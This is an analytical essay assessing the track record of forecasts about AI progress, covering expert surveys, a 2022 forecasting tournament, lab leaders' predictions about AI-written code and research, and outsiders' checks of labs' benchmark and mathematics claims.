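Biologists had a similar surprise in November 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance came decades before many in the field would have predicted. His remark is weaker evidence than Coulom's guess, because he was judging after the event what others would have predicted, and DeepMind included the remark in its own announcement.

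Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. In 2016 the typical respondent expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so around the end of 2022. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a year later it was 2047. ChatGPT's release was the main event between the two surveys. Both dates are still ahead, so the revision shows that researchers were surprised, but not which estimate was more accurate.

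The clearest early measurement comes from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. He paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI would reach on four tests by June 30, 2022, and reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. They had not expected AI to pass 50 percent until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was about 68 percent. On the two tests of image and video recognition, their forecasts were within four points of the results, one too high and the other too low.

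Extending test scores in a straight line can be misleading, because scores on most tests rise slowly near the bottom, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. Suppose a model's score rises from 1 percent to 7 percent in a year. Adding another 6 points gives 13 percent for the next year, close to what the forecasters predicted for MATH. But the odds of a correct answer have risen from 1 to 99 to 7 to 93, a factor of about 7.5. If they rise by the same factor again, the score will be 36 percent.

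*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, says the forecasters underestimated progress again the next year, and concludes that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. "Consistently" is too strong, because while predictions about language models and maths underestimated progress, those about radiologists' jobs and self-driving cars overestimated it over much the same period.

### The 2022 tournament

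A forecasting tournament largely avoids the problem of forgotten predictions, since the organizers write the questions and record every answer before anyone knows the outcomes. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments, and the rest were mainly experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

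Four of them were about progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

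The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and about 8 percent of contestants win gold. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the olympiad's own graders gave it 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Willison (2025) noted that an OpenAI model got the same score.

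On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent. All four questions depended on the same burst of progress in language models, so they count as fewer than four independent tests. Still, both groups erred in the same direction on all four, and the superforecasters erred by more.

Two people who had thought hard about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 also gave it low odds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published his forecasts next to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent.

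Participants in the same tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology, so a general habit of caution is unlikely to explain why they underestimated AI. The typical expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real amount was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and it actually cost $7.50.

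Across the 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which these simple rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

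Forecasters seem to have adjusted since then, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a set of extremely hard maths problems was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the actual score was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

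## AI labs' capability forecasts since 2023

Unlike most of the forecasters in these tournaments and surveys, the people who run AI labs have products to sell, but they also see unreleased models and internal data. Their forecasts could therefore be worse or better than an outsider's.

The table below includes only forecasts that AI labs or their leaders made after the start of 2023, that gave a date, and that described something outsiders could check by the end of 2026. Most of the wording comes from original statements, including Sam Altman's 2025 essays *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), and the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of Dario Amodei's remarks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made his January 2025 forecast on Joe Rogan's podcast. The other quotations come mainly from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*,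 which Taylor calls a convenience sample. Like older collections, it over-represents bold predictions, so the table probably contains a higher share of misses than a complete list would.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | end of 2025 | missed | Taylor |
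| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | end of 2025 | partly came true | Altman |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | AI will probably work as "a sort of midlevel engineer" | end of 2025 | depends on the reading | podcast |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | missed | Council on Foreign Relations |
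| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | missed | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects | October 2026 | no public figure | Taylor |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | end of 2026 | came true | Altman |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" in 2025, or "next year for sure" | end of 2026 | open, very likely a miss | Taylor |
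| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), 2025 | AI can take "actions over infinitely long time horizons" | end of 2026 | open | Taylor |
| Altman, October 2025 | goal of an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | came true, by OpenAI's own measurements | post on X |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | end of 2026 | came true, and was far too cautious | OpenAI |

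Nine of these forecasts have reached their deadline or come true early. Three came true, three missed, and three are partial or unclear. With only nine cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 70 percent. The nine also aren't independent. All three that came true were OpenAI's, and two of those describe the same advances in research. Four of the other six are about AI doing programmers' work.

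Musk's record on self-driving cars didn't settle how to treat his AI forecasts, but these two follow the same pattern. Taylor scored the 2024 forecast as mostly false, while noting that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By 2025 Musk had postponed the date by a year and become more certain. Some AI systems now solve research problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, but OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its agents still needed "significant human steering" on research tasks. AI is very unlikely to become better than everyone at everything by the end of December. A miss should also count more heavily against Musk, who said "for sure", than against Altman, who said "may".

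Suleyman's forecast fails if taken literally, because nobody can confirm an infinite time horizon by December. If he meant that AI could work on one problem for days, the forecast has already come true.

### Who writes the code

Press coverage overstated Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90 percent of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from his remark about AI writing all code in twelve months. Whether he was right depends on whose code is counted and how.

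| Reading | Near the September 2025 deadline | Latest figure | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, some Anthropic teams | about 90% on a minority of teams | none published | by October 2025 |
| All Anthropic code, including throwaway scripts | probably closer to 90% than 50% | none published | perhaps autumn 2025 |
| All merged code at Anthropic | about 50% | over 80% in May 2026 | probably the second half of 2026 |
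| Code at companies generally | 20–25% of production code, very roughly | 52% in spring 2026 | not yet |
| Commits to key open-source packages, with AI use declared | 0.5% | 5.3% in July 2026 | not yet |

The October 2025 figures for Anthropic are estimates by Redwood Research, based partly on private discussions with employees. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. Asked whether this meant 90 percent of all the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Many journalists repeated his first answer, as in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research was less troubled by the aggressive forecast than by his failure to say clearly that it had not come true.

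Anthropic has since published a company-wide figure in *When AI builds itself*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder gave the figure as over 90 percent in its headline but more than 80 percent in the article.

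Claude's share of the code rose from 50 to 80 percent in seven months, so the odds that a given line was Claude's rose from 1:1 to 4:1. If the odds kept multiplying at the same rate, they would reach 9:1, or 90 percent, about four months later, in September 2026. That would be 18 months after Amodei spoke instead of six, a delay factor of 3. This extrapolates from only two rough figures, but the forecast was probably wrong by about a year for Anthropic as a whole. Redwood Research, which had expected a miss, guessed in October 2025 that the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after March 2025, which may also have been slightly too short.

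For software in general, the figures are much lower and harder to compare. Six months after the forecast, a reporter at The Information asked Claude to grade it. The response was an F, with estimates that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but no other evidence from the time suggests a figure near 90 percent.

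DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports surveys of developers at more than 400 companies. On average, AI wrote 27.4 percent of code without major human rewrites in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9 percent in the second. DX treats these numbers as estimates of how much coding people hand to AI, since few developers count lines. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that ran a trained detector on 30 million Python code contributions and found that AI had helped write about a third of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024. AI use surely didn't fall over the following year, so the two methods must be measuring different things.

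Open-source software gives the lowest figures. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, looked at about 24,000 changes to 15 infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and found proof of AI authorship in less than 1 percent of them. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 code repositories for more kinds of disclosure and put the share at 4.1 percent over the same six months. In Nesbitt's data, the monthly share rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Both studies' counts are minimums because they miss undeclared AI use, so the elevenfold rise is more informative than the level.

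AI's share of the lines can also overstate its share of the work. If a programmer who writes 100 lines a day by hand keeps doing so, and an AI agent adds 900 lines of tests and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI writes 90 percent of the code without taking over any of the programmer's old work. Something like this seems to be happening. DX found that the median set of changes that developers submit for review grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. Amodei said that teams at Anthropic had become roughly ten times as productive, while Redwood Research guessed that engineers became less than twice as productive even where AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

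Amodei's twelve-month forecast that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026 came true for some individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, who said in January that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. But AI's share of code across the company was still only somewhat above 80 percent in May, so the forecast missed even at Anthropic. Because Amodei had said only that it "may" happen, this miss is much weaker evidence against him than the miss on his 90 percent forecast.

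### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI didn't publish a test when it set its goal of an automated research intern, but it described the intern more precisely before the deadline. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March that the system would handle tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI used almost the same standard when it announced success in September, so it doesn't seem to have lowered the standard after March. In his original post, Altman also said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which OpenAI didn't mention in its September announcement.

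OpenAI supported its announcement with internal data. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour its researchers worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Researchers were also asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding help sessions.

News reports described this very differently. Fortune (2026) wrote that agents produced more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI's figure measures how long the agents ran, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) called the intern's tasks menial, though that word hardly fits tasks that take a skilled researcher several days.

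The success rates are more useful, though another AI system judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the goal, since human interns need help too. In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks. It's fair to count the goal as met, but with less weight than if someone outside OpenAI had measured the result.

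### Mathematics ahead of schedule

OpenAI's most cautious forecast was also one of its least accurate. In November 2025 OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". Six months later, The Decoder reported, one of its models disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September 2026, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. A LessWrong contributor, djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

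OpenAI would not have described the year's prospects as "very small" if it had expected to solve a famous problem within that year, although being confident of significant discoveries by 2028 doesn't strictly rule out making them sooner. It may have been cautious, or it may not have foreseen what its next models could do. Either way, anyone who had automatically discounted the forecast because it came from an AI lab would have been even further off.

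In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This was one of the boldest forecasts in Taylor's collection. On December 31, 2025 it looked like typical hype, and Taylor reasonably scored it as false, but it missed by only nine months. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for the field's top journal, at a cost of at most $100,000 each. Besiroglu got odds of 3 to 1, which made the bet worth taking if the chance was above 25 percent. The bet is still open because of its cost limit, but with four years left those odds now look very generous.

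Some forecasts of test scores were too high. Another prediction that Taylor graded was that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 percent.

### How outsiders did

The table compares the labs' record with two others. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and publicly grades them twelve months later.

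| Forecasts | Number scored | Hits | Partial or unclear | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders, in the table above | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Taylor's collection, about 2025 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| State of AI Report, all years | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 |
| State of AI Report, from the 2023–2025 editions | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The report's predictions have a hit rate of 48 percent overall and 40 percent since 2023, compared with 33 percent for the lab leaders. With only nine lab forecasts, that difference could easily be luck. The predictions also vary in difficulty, because a report that needs ten a year can include some fairly safe ones, although it says it mostly chooses unlikely events. The report grades its own predictions, as OpenAI and Amodei did, but it publishes a reason for each verdict and never edits the original wording. Its latest round had two hits, five partials and three misses.

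They found that their misses were mostly about timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They scored this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the dispute.

Taylor's collection includes predictions by people with no connection to a lab, as well as Musk's 2024 forecast and Amodei's 90 percent forecast. Nine of the ten misses overestimated AI. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction that models would still fail at a kind of word puzzle. Because the collection favours bold predictions, the nine are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

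Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI labs, made the only clearly correct forecast. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on a list of difficult tasks for AI, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. He deserves credit for naming a number and a date. But predicting that something difficult won't happen within a year is usually safer than predicting that it will, and he gave no probability to show how confident he was. His prediction also covered only 2025, so it shouldn't count as evidence against the mathematical results that came afterwards.

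*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people within a few years. Early in 2026, the team behind it estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, although most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a step due in 12 months takes about 18, a delay factor of 1.5. According to Taylor, the team's original median for an AI that could match a top company's best programmer was around 2028. Later in 2025, co-author Eli Lifland published a model run with his median estimates, which put a similar milestone in May 2031. That run came before the results of 2026, so the longer estimate may turn out to be less accurate than the original.

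Professional forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning mathematical olympiad gold by 2025, underestimating progress by more than *AI 2027* overestimated it. The more recent survey by Epoch AI was much closer for 2025. Outsiders as a group therefore don't have a better record than the labs at forecasting what AI can do, though some are better at publishing their errors.

### Jobs, output and spending

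Altman's forecast for 2025 covered both technology and economics. AI agents did begin to "join the workforce" that year, at least in programming, but it is less clear that they "materially change[d] the output of companies" by the end of the year.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 developers, measured the cumulative effect of three generations of AI tools on the number of code changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised it by 40 percent, agents that work alongside a programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the effect shrank to 30 percent at a stage closer to finished software. Someone still has to decide what to build and check whether it works, and writing code faster doesn't speed up either job much. The Decoder similarly noted that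 Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the real productivity gain was unclear.

Zuckerberg's "midlevel engineer" forecast raises the same difficulty. An engineer's job, like a radiologist's, includes more than the task AI does best, and Zuckerberg gave no test for the rest. By January 2026 AI could write all of a senior engineer's code at Anthropic, which sounds like more than he promised but doesn't settle whether he was right. His later forecast, that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects by about October 2026, is much easier to check in principle, because a figure from Meta would settle it. It has quite likely come true, since the average in DX's survey had already passed half.

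Employment forecasts are even harder to score. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he expected AI to make programmers more productive at first and eventually to do everything they can do, in every industry. He gave no date for the second stage, so nobody can score that part. When he later said that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code, he added that this usually meant needing as many engineers as before, or more.

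It is hard to tell whether AI caused job losses, even after they happen. Altman said in March 2026 that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI", whether or not AI was the reason, according to Fortune (2026). Companies' announcements are therefore weak evidence of whether forecasts of AI layoffs came true.

Forecasts about research have mostly come true on time or early, while AI has taken over people's work more slowly than lab leaders expected. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof without waiting for anyone, whereas a company has to reorganize its work around a new tool. But adoption in general has not run late. People can start paying for a tool long before it replaces any workers, and customers have spent far more on AI than the labs projected. Among the 57 forecasts that the State of AI Report sorted by topic, those about adoption, products and companies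 scored 75 percent and those about research scored 63 percent, with half credit for partial hits.

Outside experts expect adoption to remain slow. Taylor quotes a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts that AI will assist with 18 percent of work hours in 2030, up from 2 percent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant" over the next few years, because people's habits change slowly.

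### The largest forecasts aren't due yet

The outcomes of the labs' most important forecasts are not yet known. In 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Taylor. It defined these as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface a person can, work on complex tasks that can take weeks, and interact with the physical world. Current systems come closest in mathematics and long computer tasks. The definition requires all four abilities, so a striking result in one subject would not be enough to confirm the forecast.

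Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if this forecast failed. In a 2026 podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said that the underlying technology had progressed about as he expected over three years, "plus or minus a year or two". A two-year margin is wide for a short-term forecast, because something predicted for two years from now could happen at any time between now and four years from now.

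Altman thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do, will probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In February 2026, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave it the same chance of arriving by 2033. These dates are only loosely comparable because each forecaster may define AGI differently.

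Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has no forecast in the main table because the ones in Taylor's collection fall due too late. He hopes that AI may help to cure all disease within about a decade, and none of his forecasts has failed so far partly because they look so far ahead. He does give a specific test for AGI, which he expects three to five years from 2025. An AI should be able to invent a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that doesn't meet his test because the AI didn't invent the conjecture, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

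## AI labs' claims about current models, checked by outsiders

Outsiders can check an AI lab's claims about what its newest model can do now, without waiting years as they must with a projection. The lab can also test the model before making these claims, so the difficulty of forecasting can't explain any errors. Such errors therefore help show how far to trust what the lab says.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

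The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are open. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open" and made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

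Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports. GPT-5 had found such papers, which is useful, but none of the ten problems was newly solved, and Weil deleted the post. Sellke's wording had been accurate, but the claim became false when a colleague repeated it in stronger terms, much as Wisconsin's governor did with Foxconn's jobs figure.

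In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The problem is how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row at unit intervals give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős conjectured that even the best arrangements would do only slightly better. The number of pairs would stay below n raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as n^1.001, once n was large enough.

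OpenAI proved that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that ε can be 0.014, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026).

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked this proof for OpenAI before outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, verified it. Several of the outside checkers had publicly criticized the October claim, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*. OpenAI chose the checkers, but it also published the proof, so anyone can look for mistakes instead of relying on the checkers' word.

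Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts also said a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically much richer, and that the model's tools were not new. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt had bet against AI writing top number theory papers cheaply, but he called this the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself".

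A correct proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that it is new. The ten October solutions could all have been correct, and a computer proof checker would still have missed the problem with Weil's post. Novelty is easy to establish for a famous question, because many people would have noticed an earlier answer, but much harder for an obscure one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude needs almost no discount for correctness or novelty, because it is written in the proof checker Lean, as Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and nobody could have overlooked an earlier proof.

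### One model, two scores

Most claims about new models are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. A model's score depends partly on which version the tester uses, how many attempts the model gets and what it can remember between steps.

| Model and benchmark | First or headline result | Other result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | 25% | about 10% | probably computing effort and model version |
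| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | model version |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 70.3% | memory |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3 | 97.5% | 49.8% | memory |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | 99.95% | tools and memory that outsiders added |

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark. The benchmark's main set has 300 research-level problems, which can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that o3 solved about 10 percent when Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested it in April 2025. OpenAI said that it had "tuned" o3 for speed.

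Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have got a higher score because it used better supporting software, more computing power per question, or different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. If Epoch's set included all of OpenAI's, the choice of problems can't explain the gap alone, because a quarter of 180 is 45 problems solved and a tenth of 290 is only 29.

More computing power can give a model more attempts at each problem. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on one try. If it gets three independent tries and only one has to be right, its score rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model will never solve some problems however often it tries. Extra tries help a user only if there is a way to tell which answer is correct.

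OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). The company therefore hadn't hidden it, but anyone who remembered only the headline result expected the model to score more than twice as high as it did.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to part of it. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know. A lab could train a model on questions it has seen. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI did so, but outsiders had good reason to want problems that OpenAI had never had access to.

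**Llama 4.** On LMArena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to launch text that Willison reproduces. That version ranked second, but it wasn't the one developers could download. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters.

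The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for features of its answers such as length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The version Meta released came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It did better in an index combining many benchmarks, where it ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

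A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. The word "experimental" was a partial disclosure, but few readers would have understood from it that they couldn't get the model with the advertised score.

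**ARC-AGI-3** is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives every model the same simple harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use.

In July 2026 OpenAI found that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on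 ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. In September it gave the next model, GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning. The adapter's memory mattered more than thinking time, since Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

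The adapted score is a better guide to what a customer can build, since OpenAI sells the same memory features to everyone, but the standard score is better for comparing companies. Many reports mistakenly compare Astra's adapted score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8 percent. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. Astra's standard score is 62.7 percent, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

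The same mistake could now make the wrong company look best. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent with the adapter. On the standard harness, however, it scored 70.3 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent.

Outsiders have also found a model to be much better than its first score suggested. Claude Opus 5 first scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.95 percent after the developers of an open-source toolkit gave it a better harness, with tools for searching files and running commands. With Nvidia's harness, the same model scored 100 percent. These scores measure the model and its tools together, so they don't mean that Opus 5 beats Fable 5.2. But they are more useful than the original 30 percent for judging what people could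 do with the model.

### Scores that only the lab can check

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published the announcement, withdrew it and republished it with five metrics changed. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and then back to 4.2. The reported score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83.

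All the scores Forlini gives for that tier match whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the test had 41 problems, Fable's ten-point drop came from four of them. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, which is plausible with so few questions. Some changes also favoured Anthropic, whose models gained up to two points on a medical test.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6 percent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 percent in the final post. OpenAI probably just switched to the better result, since ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6 percent at the highest of six effort settings and 99.9 percent at a lower one. OpenAI disclosed in the post that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", but picking the best of several noisy results makes a score slightly too high.

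The hallucination rate deserves more suspicion than the ARC-AGI-3 score, because OpenAI measured it with an internal test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found on its own benchmark that the rate fell from 92 percent for the old model to 51 percent for the new one, while OpenAI reported a fall from 12.2 to 4.2 percent. Both tests showed a large improvement, but customers can learn very little from OpenAI's 4.2 percent figure about how often Astra will make things up in their own work.

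In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." On Artificial Analysis's broad index, Astra scored the same as the model it replaced and five points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI's claim therefore needed a much larger discount than the ARC-AGI-3 score, which an outside organization had measured and published along with the test conditions.

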